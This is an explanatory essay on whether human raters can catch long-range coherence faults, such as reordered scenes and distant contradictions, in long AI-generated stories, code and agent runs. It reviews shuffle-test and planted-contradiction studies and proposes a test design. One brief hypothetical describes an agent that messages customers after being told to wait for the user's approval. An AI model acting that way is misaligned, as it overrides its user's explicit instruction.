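# Whether human raters can judge coherence in long AI-generated outputs

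## What long-horizon coherence is and what judging it requires

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write stories of tens of thousands of words, change many files of a program at once and work through tasks that take hundreds of steps. To evaluate this work, developers and researchers ask people, called raters (or annotators in many studies), to score, compare or mark up the output. The raters' verdicts determine how models rank, and researchers also use them as the standard for checking automatic judges. Both uses assume that a rater who has read a long output would notice if its parts did not fit together.

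There is no fixed threshold for "long". Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, start at 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 2,600 English words. They call manual assessment infeasible at such lengths, which is probably too strong, since people do read and annotate longer outputs, slowly and at some cost. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, covered lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected published novels that average 121,000 tokens, the longest running to 397,000.

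Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, produce even longer outputs. An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, action and tool result. *The Agent Board* (2026) lists one set of terminal tasks on which runs average 239 episodes and 9.8 million tokens, and a simulated business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens. These totals may count the same text each time the model re-reads it, so a rater would probably have less to read than they suggest.

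Much of the direct evidence on how people judge coherence comes from texts far shorter than this range. The earlier story datasets in Yang and Jin's comparison have average lengths between 79 and 2,500 tokens. Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, used emails, reviews and forum posts of 100 to 300 words, and Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *CoheSentia*, used generated stories of about 150 tokens. Both pairs of researchers said they avoided longer texts because labelling them would have been tedious. Their raters could judge coherence with the whole text fresh in mind, which isn't possible at the end of a novel.

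### Fluency, local coherence and global coherence

Fluency is how natural and grammatical each sentence is on its own, while coherence concerns the relations between sentences. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reproduces rating criteria, including a pair that defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences and coherence as the collective quality of all of them.

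Local coherence is whether each sentence or step follows from those just before it. Global coherence is whether the parts of the whole output fit together in order, facts, purpose and conclusion. Linguists have made this distinction since at least the 1970s. *BBScore* (2023), which reviews that work, describes global coherence as keeping to a main topic. That description is too narrow for readers of novels or programs, since a story can stay on topic and still contradict itself. Long-horizon coherence is global coherence in an output so long that related parts lie far apart.

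Here is a very short story that is sound:

> The bridge at Orrin burned down in March, and after that the only way over the river was Piet's ferry. Marta learned to plan her week round it. In November the hospital rang about her brother. The ferry did not run at night, so she sat on the landing until six, and he was dead when she arrived.

The next version is fluent, and locally incoherent:

> The bridge at Orrin burned down in March. Her brother has always preferred the window seat. Piet therefore rang the hospital about the paint. It does not run at night.

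A rater can reject that after two sentences. In the last version each sentence follows from the one before, and the whole is broken:

> The bridge at Orrin burned down in March, and after that the only way over the river was Piet's ferry. Marta learned to plan her week round it. In November the hospital rang about her brother. She took the car, crossed the bridge in ten minutes and was holding his hand by midnight.

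The clash is easy to see at this length. If 9,000 words separated the fire from the drive, no single page would contain anything wrong. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) produced a milder form of this effect in texts of up to 512 words. They reordered blocks of consecutive sentences, so each block still read correctly.

A long story can fail as a whole by contradicting an established fact (a continuity error), putting scenes in the wrong order, or never delivering a confrontation that the opening promised. Wan and Chen's story-writing system keeps a list of setups that still need a resolution, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question, alongside its records of characters and past events. Omissions are difficult for raters because there is no specific passage to object to.

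Some inconsistencies span much more of a story than others. Li and colleagues recorded where each story first established a fact and where it later contradicted that fact. The average gap for geographical contradictions was 31.0% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of narrative perspective, it was 4.7%, or about 420 words. A language model found these errors, so the averages exclude any it missed.

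The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the text. Wan and Chen point out that characters and events accumulate roughly in step with length, but each new passage must be consistent with everything before it. A story that establishes 100 facts has 4,950 pairs of facts that could in principle clash, and one with 1,000 facts has 499,500. Most pairs are unrelated, but a rater does not know in advance which ones matter.

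In code, the equivalent fault occurs when parts work separately but not together. Suppose one module of a booking program writes dates with the day first, and another, forty files away, reads them with the month first. Each module is tidy and passes its own tests, but a booking for 3 April is read as one for 4 March. A reviewer who reads the files in order will catch the error only if they remember, on reaching the second module, which format the first one used.

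In an agent's run, the early fact is often an instruction. Suppose a user first asks the agent not to write to any customer until she has approved the list. Two hundred steps later, the agent completes the list and sends the messages. That would be a natural next step if not for the opening request. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents operate a simulated vending machine, uses "long-term coherence" in a related but different sense, to mean a model's ability to carry out tasks over long time horizons. Each sub-task is very simple, yet performance often deteriorates as the run goes on. A poor result can prompt someone to read the trajectory, but it does not show which step conflicted with an earlier one.

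### Keeping coherence apart from accuracy and quality

Unlike factual accuracy, which depends on whether a text matches the world, coherence depends on how the text's parts relate to each other. A report that uses the same wrong population figure on every page is coherent but inaccurate. Under the rater instructions in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (2022), an article whose sections come in a sensible order counts as coherent even if some of them contain repeated sentences or obviously wrong numbers.

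Other schemes combine coherence with factual accuracy. Maimon and Tsarfaty based theirs on the linguist Tanya Reinhart's three conditions for a coherent text: cohesion (each sentence connects formally to the others, for instance by referring to something already introduced), consistency (all the sentences can be true in the same world) and relevance (the sentences bear on the topic). Under consistency, raters could tick a conflict with earlier sentences or a conflict with their own knowledge of the world, so anyone measuring coherence alone has to count those two answers separately.

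Quality is broader than coherence. The rater instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) sensibly define fluency and coherence separately, but then define quality as how human-like, fluent and coherent the text seems, so a high quality score might reflect any of these. In Yang and Jin's analysis of what readers write about novels, coherence is one part of plot and structure, which is one of eight main criteria. Others include characters, themes and enjoyment, so readers can still rate a gripping book highly despite a contradiction in its plot.

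Rating fluency and coherence separately can reveal differences between systems that an evaluation of fluency alone could miss. In *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models* (2020), three university students scored passages from several systems for both. The systems' fluency scores were close, but their coherence scores differed clearly, both for whole passages and for single sentences.

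### What catching a distant fault takes

To object to Marta's drive, a rater must take in that the bridge burned down, recall it when the car reaches the river, recognise that the two statements conflict, and decide that the author did not intend the conflict. If any step fails, the score sheet shows no objection, regardless of which step it was.

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) summarises a psychological account of how readers check coherence as they read. In this account, a new sentence automatically activates related material from earlier in the text or from long-term memory. The reader links the two, and a quick pattern-matching check tests whether the link holds. The reader moves on once the result seems coherent enough. This can all happen without a decision to check anything, and the reader may not become aware of a mismatch.

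Readers also don't usually go back to check earlier text. The eye-tracking data in *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* show that when a later reference did not match its antecedent, most backward glances stayed within the same line and few went more than a line or two up. Readers resolved the mismatch using what they remembered. Being able to scroll back through a long output therefore helps a rater little until something has already made them suspicious.

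Readers of short texts seem to remember the relevant facts but fail to notice when a later sentence contradicts them. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, asked people to judge whether target sentences were consistent with what they had read, and the readers overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, answers about the inconsistent facts were about as accurate as answers about the consistent ones. Frick and Schüler's memory test also suggests that readers retain the earlier fact. After stories that contradicted themselves, between 66% and 74% of answers named the version that came first. When a hundred pages separate two conflicting statements, readers may well also fail to store or recall the first one, and experiments on stories of under 200 words cannot measure how often that happens.

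Finally, the rater must decide whether the contradiction is intentional. Someone may have rebuilt the bridge over the summer, or Marta may be lying. Li and colleagues concede that their method treats every contradiction as an error and cannot distinguish an error from a surprise ending or a fact withheld on purpose. Readers also report inconsistencies where there are none. In two of their experiments, Frick and Schüler included stories in which the characters see "a game" and later return to "the chess game". The two descriptions are compatible, but readers marked the later sentence as inconsistent 25% of the time in one experiment and 27% in the other.

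### Detecting, noticing, scoring and agreeing

"Can raters judge coherence?" covers four questions, and a good answer to one of them says little about the rest.

Frick and Schüler tested whether raters can detect a fault when told to look for it. In their first experiment, 180 participants saw a worked example of an inconsistency, then judged every sentence of 20 stories, each about 16 sentences long. They caught 57% of the contradictions, even though conditions for finding faults are seldom so favourable.

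Ordinary rating tasks do not warn raters about faults, so raters have to notice them unprompted. Reading times offer partial evidence of whether they do. People slow down at a sentence that contradicts an earlier one, but Singer and colleagues found this slowing with the same sort of material whose contradictions their readers often failed to report, so a reader who slows down has not necessarily noticed the contradiction. It seems safe to assume that unprompted raters do no better than warned ones on the same text, and they may do much worse.

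A rater may notice a fault without lowering the score for it. In Maimon and Tsarfaty's data, the more cohesion faults raters marked in a story, the lower the final coherence score they gave, with a correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The correlation was −0.63 for consistency faults and −0.44 for irrelevant material. Cohesion faults were also the most common, which may account for part of the difference. Still, even in stories short enough to read in a minute, the score was most strongly correlated with faults visible in the connections between sentences.

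Agreement among raters is easy to measure because it can be computed without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, it can't show that the raters' judgments are correct.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To measure detection, an evaluator needs outputs whose faults are already known. The usual way to get them is to insert a planted fault, a known defect, into some of the outputs and leave the others alone. Imagine 100 stories, 20 of them faulty, and one rater:

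| | Rater marks it faulty | Rater marks it sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story is faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Story is sound | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of faulty stories that the rater catches, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the rater's reports that are correct, 12 of 16, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound stories that the rater marks as faulty, 4 of 80, or 5%. Simple accuracy is 88%, which overstates the rater's skill, because a rater who called every story sound without reading any would get 80%.

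Recall can also be measured as the share of individual errors found. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 generated stories, and their two professional novelists found 171, a recall of 17.1%. A reader who finds one of five errors in a story has a recall of 20% by this measure, but counts as successful if the test is whether they found any error in the story.

Precision depends on how common faults are, even when the rater's behaviour stays the same. Frick and Schüler's readers had a recall of 57% and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound target sentences. If half of all targets are faulty, roughly 93% of such a reader's reports are correct. If only one in twenty is faulty, the share drops to about 43%. Precision measured on a test set full of planted faults will therefore be higher than the same rater's precision on mostly sound work.

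Cohen's kappa is the common measure of agreement between two raters, and it corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two raters each flag 16 of the 100 stories and give the same verdict on 90. If they had each flagged 16 at random, they would agree on about 73, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa, used for graded scales, penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

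Agreement values vary widely with the task. Laban and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for people distinguishing original news articles from reordered ones. When Lai and Tetreault asked for a coherence rating from 1 to 3, experts reached weighted kappas between 0.18 and 0.39 depending on the type of text, and untrained online workers between 0.06 and 0.16. Low values like these suggest that raters interpret the question differently. High values also need checking. In Frick and Schüler's first experiment, seven participants pressed the "consistent" key for every sentence of every story, so any two of them agreed completely even though they reported no contradictions.

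## Checking whether raters notice a changed order

Reordering a text is one of the easiest ways to plant a fault in it, because a program can do it and nobody has to annotate anything. The evaluator takes a sound text, rearranges its parts and asks raters to tell the result from the original. Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced this shuffle test in 2008 to evaluate computer models of coherence. People do very well at it, at least on short news articles, but that may not mean they are good judges of overall structure.

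### How the test works

In the basic version, a program splits a text into sentences and puts them in random order. This is what can happen to the four sentences about Marta and the ferry:

> The ferry did not run at night, so she sat on the landing until six, and he was dead when she arrived. Marta learned to plan her week round it. The bridge at Orrin burned down in March, and after that the only way over the river was Piet's ferry. In November the hospital rang about her brother.

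Laban and colleagues made the test harder by moving blocks of k sentences instead of single ones, and called this the k-block shuffle. With blocks of two, the same story can become:

> In November the hospital rang about her brother. The ferry did not run at night, so she sat on the landing until six, and he was dead when she arrived. The bridge at Orrin burned down in March, and after that the only way over the river was Piet's ferry. Marta learned to plan her week round it.

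The first result is confusing, but the second nearly works as a story. Its most obvious flaw is that "her brother" appears before any woman has been mentioned. If it said "Marta's brother" instead, many readers would take it for a story that opens with the death and then goes back to explain it.

Laban and colleagues wanted a harder test because a language model trained on shuffled news articles had reached 97.8% accuracy on the ordinary one. They suspected that it had learned to recognise shuffling rather than coherence, so they tested models that had never trained on shuffled text. A version of GPT-2 averaged 94.5% across news articles, legal bills and Reddit posts when single sentences were moved, and 77.9% when blocks of five were moved. With blocks of five, its accuracy on the Reddit posts alone was 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

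### The human result

For the human comparison, Laban and colleagues used 500 Wall Street Journal articles, 100 for each block size from one to five sentences. At least two raters judged each article. Accuracy was 97.5% for single sentences and between 93% and 96% for larger blocks. Agreement was high at every block size, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.94. Raters took about 40% longer with blocks of three to five sentences than with blocks of one or two.

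The raters were some of the researchers and one native English speaker with proofreading experience, whom they hired online for $15 an hour. All of them knew to look for a changed order, and the researchers knew exactly how the program had changed it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the task is possible, but it provides little evidence of how a rater would do with a general coherence scale and no warning.

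The paper does not state whether the human raters saw one version of each article or both. The models got both and had to pick the less probable one. Lin, Ng and Kan (2011) also compared a text with its permutation in *Automatically Evaluating Text Coherence Using Discourse Relations*, explaining in their slides that coherence is relative. The number of versions matters because a rater with both only has to decide which reads better, while a rater with one must decide whether it reads badly enough to count as shuffled. In the standard statistical model of such choices, someone who is right 95% of the time with two versions would be right about 88% of the time with one. Raters of AI outputs usually have no intact original for comparison, so if Laban and colleagues showed both versions, the lower figure would be the relevant one.

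### Counting broken joins

The articles were also short, because Laban and colleagues cut every text to at most 20 sentences to keep the amount of displacement comparable. A 20-sentence article has 19 joins between consecutive sentences. Shuffling single sentences can break all 19, while shuffling blocks of five can break only the three joins between the four blocks. A random order also leaves some joins intact by chance. With b blocks, the average number of broken joins is (b − 1)²/b, shown in the third column below.

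| Sentences per block | Most joins that can break | Average broken by a random order | Human accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy, same source of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 18.1 | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.1 | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 96.0% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 94.0% | 85.3% |

GPT-2's accuracy falls as the number of broken joins decreases, while human accuracy barely changes. This could mean that people follow the structure of the whole article. It could equally mean that they need to notice only one broken join, and even shuffling in blocks of five sentences nearly always leaves one.

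A rough calculation shows that a rater could match the human raters' score on blocks of five, about 94%, without knowing what the article as a whole is about. Suppose the rater sees both versions, spots each broken join half the time, and guesses when none stands out. With three broken joins, the chance of spotting at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Guessing correctly on half of the remainder brings accuracy to about 94%. Some random orders break only one or two joins, so the rater would have to spot about 65% of broken joins to reach the same accuracy across all orders.

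An informal test suggests that 65% is realistic for someone who looks only at neighbouring sentences. *Coherence of sentence sequences* (2019), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, showed readers 12 pairs of adjacent sentences from books and news stories, each in both orders, and asked them to pick the original order. The post left out pairs with obvious clues, such as a name in one sentence and a pronoun for it in the other. About 170 people answered, and *Coherence Quiz answers* reports that they were right 89% of the time. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, and half of those guesses were right, they could tell the order in about 78% of cases.

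Scores on individual pairs ranged from 67% to 99%. In the easier examples discussed in the first post, one sentence answers a question in the other, begins with "But", or refers to "the men" when the other introduces "two men". The quiz reversed neighbouring sentences, whereas a block shuffle joins sentences from different parts of an article, so the 78% doesn't apply exactly to block shuffles. The quiz was also not a proper experiment, as noted in the post. Still, readers can often tell the order of two sentences without seeing the rest of the article.

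In news articles, raters can also notice a changed order without looking at the joins between blocks, because the original first sentence usually reads like an opening. One reader of the quiz pointed out that a broad claim followed by "according to" and a source is a cliché of first sentences in journalism. When a program shuffles four blocks at random, a different block comes first three times out of four, and the text begins in the middle of a report, perhaps with the surname of someone who hasn't been introduced.

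The extra 40% of time also fits this explanation. The first bad join can come after one sentence when single sentences are shuffled, but only after at least five when blocks of five are shuffled. Laban and colleagues interpret the extra time to mean that larger blocks demand more attention. They are surely right, but attention to joins would produce the same delay. They suggest that longer texts would allow blocks of 20 sentences and so a better test of global coherence. This would help only if raters could no longer detect the shuffling from the joins between blocks.

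A shuffled text may still be coherent, so a rater who accepts it has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tested language models on five-sentence stories. In one condition, they shuffled the first four sentences and left the last in place. The last sentence was less predictable for GPT-2 after the shuffled context only 50% of the time. The researchers found that in some stories the ending followed perfectly well from the sentence now before it. They also object that shuffling damages many things at once, such as pronouns, connectives and the sequence of events, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the judge relied on. They tested no human raters, but both problems apply to people too.

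### Scores for reordered texts

Most evaluations ask for a score, so it matters how far a wrong order pulls the score down. Lapata (2006), in *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, compared ratings with Kendall's tau, a measure of how far an order departs from the original. For a text of N sentences there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of sentences, and

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in the wrong relative order) / (all pairs).

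The original order has a tau of 1 and the exact reverse a tau of −1. Eight sentences make 28 pairs, so if seven pairs are in the wrong order, tau is 0.5.

Lapata took eight reports of eight sentences each, on subjects such as natural disasters and drug arrests, and produced eight orders of each, spread across the range of tau. To reduce explicit links between sentences, she replaced pronouns with the names they stood for if the name was in another sentence, and she left out texts with connectives such as "but" and "therefore". Each of 179 volunteers then rated how comprehensible eight texts were, from 1 to 7, and no volunteer saw two orders of the same report. She warned them in the instructions that the sentences of some texts might seem scrambled.

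The texts closest to the original order averaged 5.35, and those closest to the reverse averaged 3.97. Readers rated the nearly reversed texts lower, but still almost at the midpoint of the scale, even though they knew about the scrambling and each text had only eight sentences. The question may be part of the reason, since a reader can work out what happened from a badly ordered report and therefore call it comprehensible. The correlation between tau and a text's average rating was 0.45, so order accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

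Liu, Zeng and Li (2020) found a much stronger relation in *Evaluating Text Coherence at Sentence and Paragraph Levels*. They used two computer models to try to restore the sentence order of 40 abstracts of scientific papers, and three of six judges rated each of the 80 results for coherence from 1 to 5. Tau accounted for 57% of the variation in the average ratings. The share of sentences in the right position accounted for 62%, and a measure that gives extra credit for unbroken runs of sentences in the original order accounted for 67%.

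The two experiments differ in texts, scales and judges, so comparing a fifth directly with 57% would be unfair. But one difference may help explain the gap. Liu and colleagues mention that abstracts contain many connecting words that hint at the order, the kind of clue that Lapata had removed. If raters rely on these clues, their scores should follow the order more closely when the clues are present, and these results fit that pattern.

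The success of the measure based on unbroken runs supports the same conclusion. Different order measures can give opposite rankings of the same two texts. If each odd-numbered sentence in a 20-sentence text is swapped with the next one (2, 1, 4, 3 and so on), tau is still about 0.89, because only 10 of 190 pairs are in the wrong order, yet all 19 joins between sentences have changed. If the text is instead divided into four blocks of five and the blocks are put in reverse order, with the sentences inside each block left as they were, tau drops to −0.58, although only three joins have changed. The first text would be unpleasant to read but would keep its overall plan, while the second would read smoothly within each block but present the blocks backwards. A rater of global coherence ought to mark the second one lower. Liu and colleagues remark that sentences kept together in runs give a smoother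 reading experience, so their judges may have done the opposite. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from 80 short abstracts and there was no test of whether 67% is reliably higher than 57%.

Liu and colleagues' judges may also have scored some texts higher because they had already read another version, a problem any evaluator could repeat by accident. Each judge saw both models' arrangements of the same abstracts, and four of the six rated the same model's versions first. By the second reading they already knew what the abstract was about, and the second model scored slightly higher than the order measures would predict. The researchers attributed this to familiarity, since a rater who has already pieced together a scrambled text will find the next version easier, whatever its order.

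We don't yet know how raters score when nobody has mentioned order. Lapata warned her raters about it. Liu and colleagues gave no instructions beyond the scale and don't state whether the judges knew about the reordering, but the top of the scale referred to whether one could tell a human text from a machine's, so the judges knew to expect something odd. The closest to an uninformed test is Lapata's second experiment, in which 32 other people read the reports for understanding, one sentence at a time. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on each sentence when the order was close to the original and 7.3 seconds when it was far from it, about 26% more. The changed order clearly made reading harder, but nobody asked them whether they had noticed anything wrong.

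### Scrambled music, speech and stories

Psychologists have scrambled longer material than this, especially music, which they can cut between bars, phrases or whole sections. *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech* (Farbood, Heeger and colleagues, 2015) reviews the behavioural experiments. Several of these, including work by Barbara Tillmann and Emmanuel Bigand, suggest that events more than a few seconds earlier have little influence on what a listener perceives. Others suggest that listeners are not very sensitive to music scrambled phrase by phrase. But Philippe Lalitte and Bigand found that listeners were sensitive to scrambling in contemporary art music, so the result may depend on the style.

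Farbood and colleagues then looked for sensitivity to order in the brain. They scanned experienced pianists listening to the first four and a quarter minutes of the last movement of Brahms's First Piano Concerto, the same recording played backwards, and three scrambled versions. The scrambled versions randomly reordered the excerpt's 193 bars, its 40 phrases (averaging about six seconds), or its seven sections (averaging 38 seconds). The researchers measured how similarly each brain region's activity rose and fell across listeners. Regions that process basic sound showed similar activity across listeners for every version, including the backwards one. Some frontal and parietal regions did so only for the intact piece. Since the seven-section version kept the music within each section in order, those regions seem to depend on structure that lasts longer than about 38 seconds.

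Some of the advantage of the intact piece may come from fresher listeners, because it always came first in the first round of listening. Responses were generally more consistent in that round than in the second, and the main analysis used only the first. An earlier experiment by Yulia Lerner and others, which Farbood and colleagues reanalysed, is still a useful comparison with speech. People listened to a seven-minute story and to versions scrambled by word, sentence and paragraph. Activity in the higher regions depended on tens of seconds of preceding speech. Seven minutes of speech is roughly a thousand words, which is closer to the length of a chapter than anything in the shuffle tests, though still far shorter than a novel.

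The pianists were only asked to listen attentively, so these results don show that they noticed the changed order. A brain region can respond differently to a scrambled piece even if the listener couldn't say what was wrong with it. We also can't assume that the weak results for music apply to text. Farbood and colleagues point out that music has no precise, explicit meaning, which they suggest is one possible reason listeners might miss its long structures. A story in which a character attends a funeral and then falls ill gives a reader much more to object to than a concerto with two sections swapped.

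They also offer an explanation for their surprising result that does seem relevant to prose. Brahms's concerto has dramatic shifts in texture and dynamics, while the Baroque and Classical pieces in the earlier experiments mostly do not. Listeners may find a changed order harder to notice in more uniform music. If so, raters would find a changed order harder to notice in a long AI-generated report with a steady tone than in one with marked changes of voice.

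Stories raise a further difficulty because readers repair them. In the 1970s, researchers such as Walter Kintsch and Perry Thorndyke broadly agreed that people store a story in a standard form, even when the text departs from it. When Bower and colleagues (1979) gave people accounts of familiar activities with some of the actions out of order, people tended to recall the actions in their usual order. In *Development of children's use of a story schema*, children and 40 college students heard normal or scrambled stories. Scrambling generally made recall worse, and older participants were clearly better at turning a scrambled story back into a good one.

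Skilled adult readers may be especially likely to put events in their proper order as they read and then remember a coherent story. This helps them understand the text but makes it harder to rate, because a score collected at the end may describe the story they reconstructed rather than the one on the page. Raters of long outputs should therefore be able to record objections as they read instead of relying on memory.

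### An order test for long texts

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested human raters on reordered AI texts of many thousands of words. The procedure below combines precautions from experiments on shorter texts, but nobody has yet tried it as a whole. It tests only whether raters notice a changed order. Testing whether they notice contradictions between distant passages would require planting contradictions separately.

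A test could use a generated story of 9,000 words, in twelve scenes of about 750 words. An editor first lists which scenes depend on which others. If Marta waits for the ferry in scene 8 because the bridge burns down in scene 3, swapping those scenes creates a real fault, provided the editor has cut any later reminder that the fire came first. The editor also looks for two scenes, about equally far apart, that can be swapped without harm, such as two separate visits to the market. This gives three versions of the story: the original, one with a harmful swap and one with a harmless swap. Both swaps break four joins between scenes, as long as the swapped scenes aren't neighbours or at either end of the story. If raters object to the harmless swap as often as to the harmful one, they are reacting to the broken joins.

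The cuts should fall at section breaks, where readers already expect a change of time or place. The editor then smooths the joins, as Lapata did with pronouns. Farbood and colleagues did the same with sound, blending the ends of neighbouring segments and evening out the loudness. In a story this means replacing "he" with a name where the earlier mention has moved, removing phrases such as "the next morning", and renumbering chapters. The original needs the same kinds of edits in the same places, or raters could identify the altered versions by traces of editing. The editor must leave the facts alone, because a change such as turning the fire into a memory of a fire would make the story coherent again.

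Other people should then check the joins. They see a genuine join next to an artificial one, each showing only the last 100 words before a scene break and the first 100 after it, and say which is genuine. If they do much better than 50%, the joins still reveal the changed order and need more work. The Language Log quiz shows why this check is worthwhile.

Each rater reads one version of a story, to avoid the familiarity effect that Liu and colleagues encountered. In the first stage, the rater knows nothing about the exchange, gives a coherence score, and notes anything that seems out of place while reading. In the second stage, the evaluator explains that some stories contain exchanged scenes and asks whether this one does, and which scenes they are. The rater answers once from memory and again after going back through the text. The uninformed stage has to come first because a rater can't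 forget the warning. A separate group should get the warning before reading, to show what people can find when they know what to look for.

Raters should be asked to name the exchanged scenes because they can correctly answer yes for the wrong reason. Twelve scenes make 66 possible pairs, so a random guess has only a 1 in 66 chance of naming the exchanged pair. For recall, the evaluator should therefore count only the harmful exchanges that raters locate. Any exchange raters report in an original story is a false alarm. The evaluator should record the first-stage scores in a separate column, since a rater may have given the story full marks but still find the exchange easily once told of it.

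The first stage would have a moderate cost of about $5,600. Estimating a recall near 50% to within about seven percentage points takes roughly 200 independent readings of the harmful version. Adding as many for each of the other two versions brings the total to 600. One reading takes about 38 minutes at 240 words a minute, so the stage requires about 375 hours, which I have priced at the rate Laban and colleagues paid their proofreader. The readings should cover many stories, because 200 readings of the same story would mostly measure how noticeable one particular exchange is.

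If uninformed raters score the harmful version the same as the original but warned raters find the exchange, adding a question about order to the rating form will probably help. If warned raters also miss the exchange after going back through the text, a good score from them is no evidence that a story of that length is in the right order.

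## Checking whether raters notice distant contradictions

A story can have every scene in the right order and still contradict itself. Planting a contradiction is harder than reordering scenes, because someone has to confirm that the altered story is inconsistent. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a set of stories with planted contradictions, called FlawedFictions, and paid students to check some of them for contradictions. The students identified about two thirds of the faulty stories, working under good conditions with texts of about two pages.

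### What counts as a continuity error

Ahuja and colleagues start from the statements that are true in a story. Call the story f, the set of its true statements F, and one suspect statement φₑ. The suspect statement is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ).

Here F \ {φₑ} is everything in the story except the suspect statement, and ¬φₑ is the negation of that statement. The test is whether the rest of the story implies that the suspect statement is false. In the broken version of Marta's story, the suspect statement is that she drove across the bridge in November. The rest of the story establishes that the bridge burned down in March and that the ferry was the only way over afterwards, so she can't have driven across.

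The test also works in reverse. If we leave out the fire instead, Marta's drive implies that the bridge was still standing. Both statements meet the definition, and we can't determine from logic alone which one is wrong. An evaluator should therefore accept a report that names either statement as the error, as long as the rater has identified the contradiction between them.

Many contradictions depend on something the story never states. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to discover what his dying word meant. The clash appears only when the viewer adds that nobody hears the last words of someone who dies alone. Ahuja and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition, which adds any of the reader's beliefs that also hold in the story's world. Under their rule, taken from the philosopher David Lewis, a belief carries over if a world where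 both the story and the belief are true is closer to the world as the reader knows it than one where the story is true but the belief is false. London's geography carries over into the Sherlock Holmes stories, but the belief that horses can't talk doesn't carry over into a fairy tale with a talking horse. Two careful raters can disagree about a contradiction simply because they bring different beliefs to the story.

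Under either version of the definition, a contradiction counts the same no matter how far apart the statements are or how much they matter. Dr Watson's war wound, which moves from one part of his body to another between books, counts as much as a contradiction that ruins the plot.

### How the benchmark plants a contradiction

Language models do most of the work of planting contradictions. A model divides a story into three acts and lists the facts about characters and setting that the first act establishes. It then rates how much each fact matters later on a four-point scale. The program keeps only facts with the two middle ratings, because negating a trivial fact might change nothing in the later acts and negating a central one could turn the story into nonsense.

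Next, the model rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact were false. In Marta's case, the bridge never burns, so in November she drives over it. Finally, the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts:

patched story = A₁ · A₂(fact negated) · A₃(fact negated).

The bridge burns in the first act, and Marta drives across it in the third.

The rewritten acts were sometimes still compatible with the original fact, so the researchers filtered the stories. A model checked the changed lines five times, and a story was kept only if the model flagged them as an error at least four times. At least three people then judged each proposed error, and a majority had to accept it. About 70% of roughly 300 stories passed, leaving 207 faulty stories, and the researchers added 207 unaltered ones.

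This method can make a planted fault easier to notice than a natural one. One faulty story retells the legend of Sir Launcelot in old-fashioned prose. He is courteous and delights in the success of others, but the planted text mentions his "aloof demeanor and his singular pursuit of personal glory", which sounds much more modern than the sentences around it. In another story, the narrator never sees some girls again after supper, but they return twice in the rewritten acts, so a reader has two chances to notice the contradiction.

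The unaltered stories can also contain errors. When models reported errors in them, the researchers asked people to check the reports. The checkers accepted 8 of 37 reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini, and the researchers left those stories out of the final scores. Anyone planting faults should check the unaltered stories in the same way, or a careful rater will lose marks for finding a real contradiction.

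### What nine students found

Nine undergraduate English majors provided the human baseline by judging 50 of the stories, with three responses per story. The full set of stories averages 731 words. The students received the same instructions as the models, so they knew that a story might contain a continuity error. They earned $5 per story, plus a 30% bonus for accuracy above 70%. The rate was based on 15 minutes per story, enough time to read a story of average length almost five times at 240 words a minute.

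The students' accuracy was 0.76, their precision 0.84 and their recall 0.64. These figures fit a sample of 25 faulty and 25 sound stories in which the students caught 16 of the faulty ones and wrongly reported three of the sound ones, a false alarm rate of 12%. With only 25 faulty stories, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

The researchers also scored whether the students located the contradictions. In a faulty story, a student had to mark at least one sentence that established the original fact and at least one that contradicted it, while in a sound story the student only had to report no error. The combined score was 0.68, or 34 of 50 stories. If 22 of those were sound stories, the students located the contradiction in only 12 of the 25 faulty ones. In about a quarter of the stories they correctly called faulty, they must have marked something else or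 found only half of the contradiction.

Ahuja and colleagues attribute most of the misses to overlooked details, which they connect to the limits of working memory. The students rarely made reasoning errors. This explanation comes from reading the students' answers, not from an experiment, but it is plausible because, for each planted error, a majority of other people had agreed that it was an error once they saw it.

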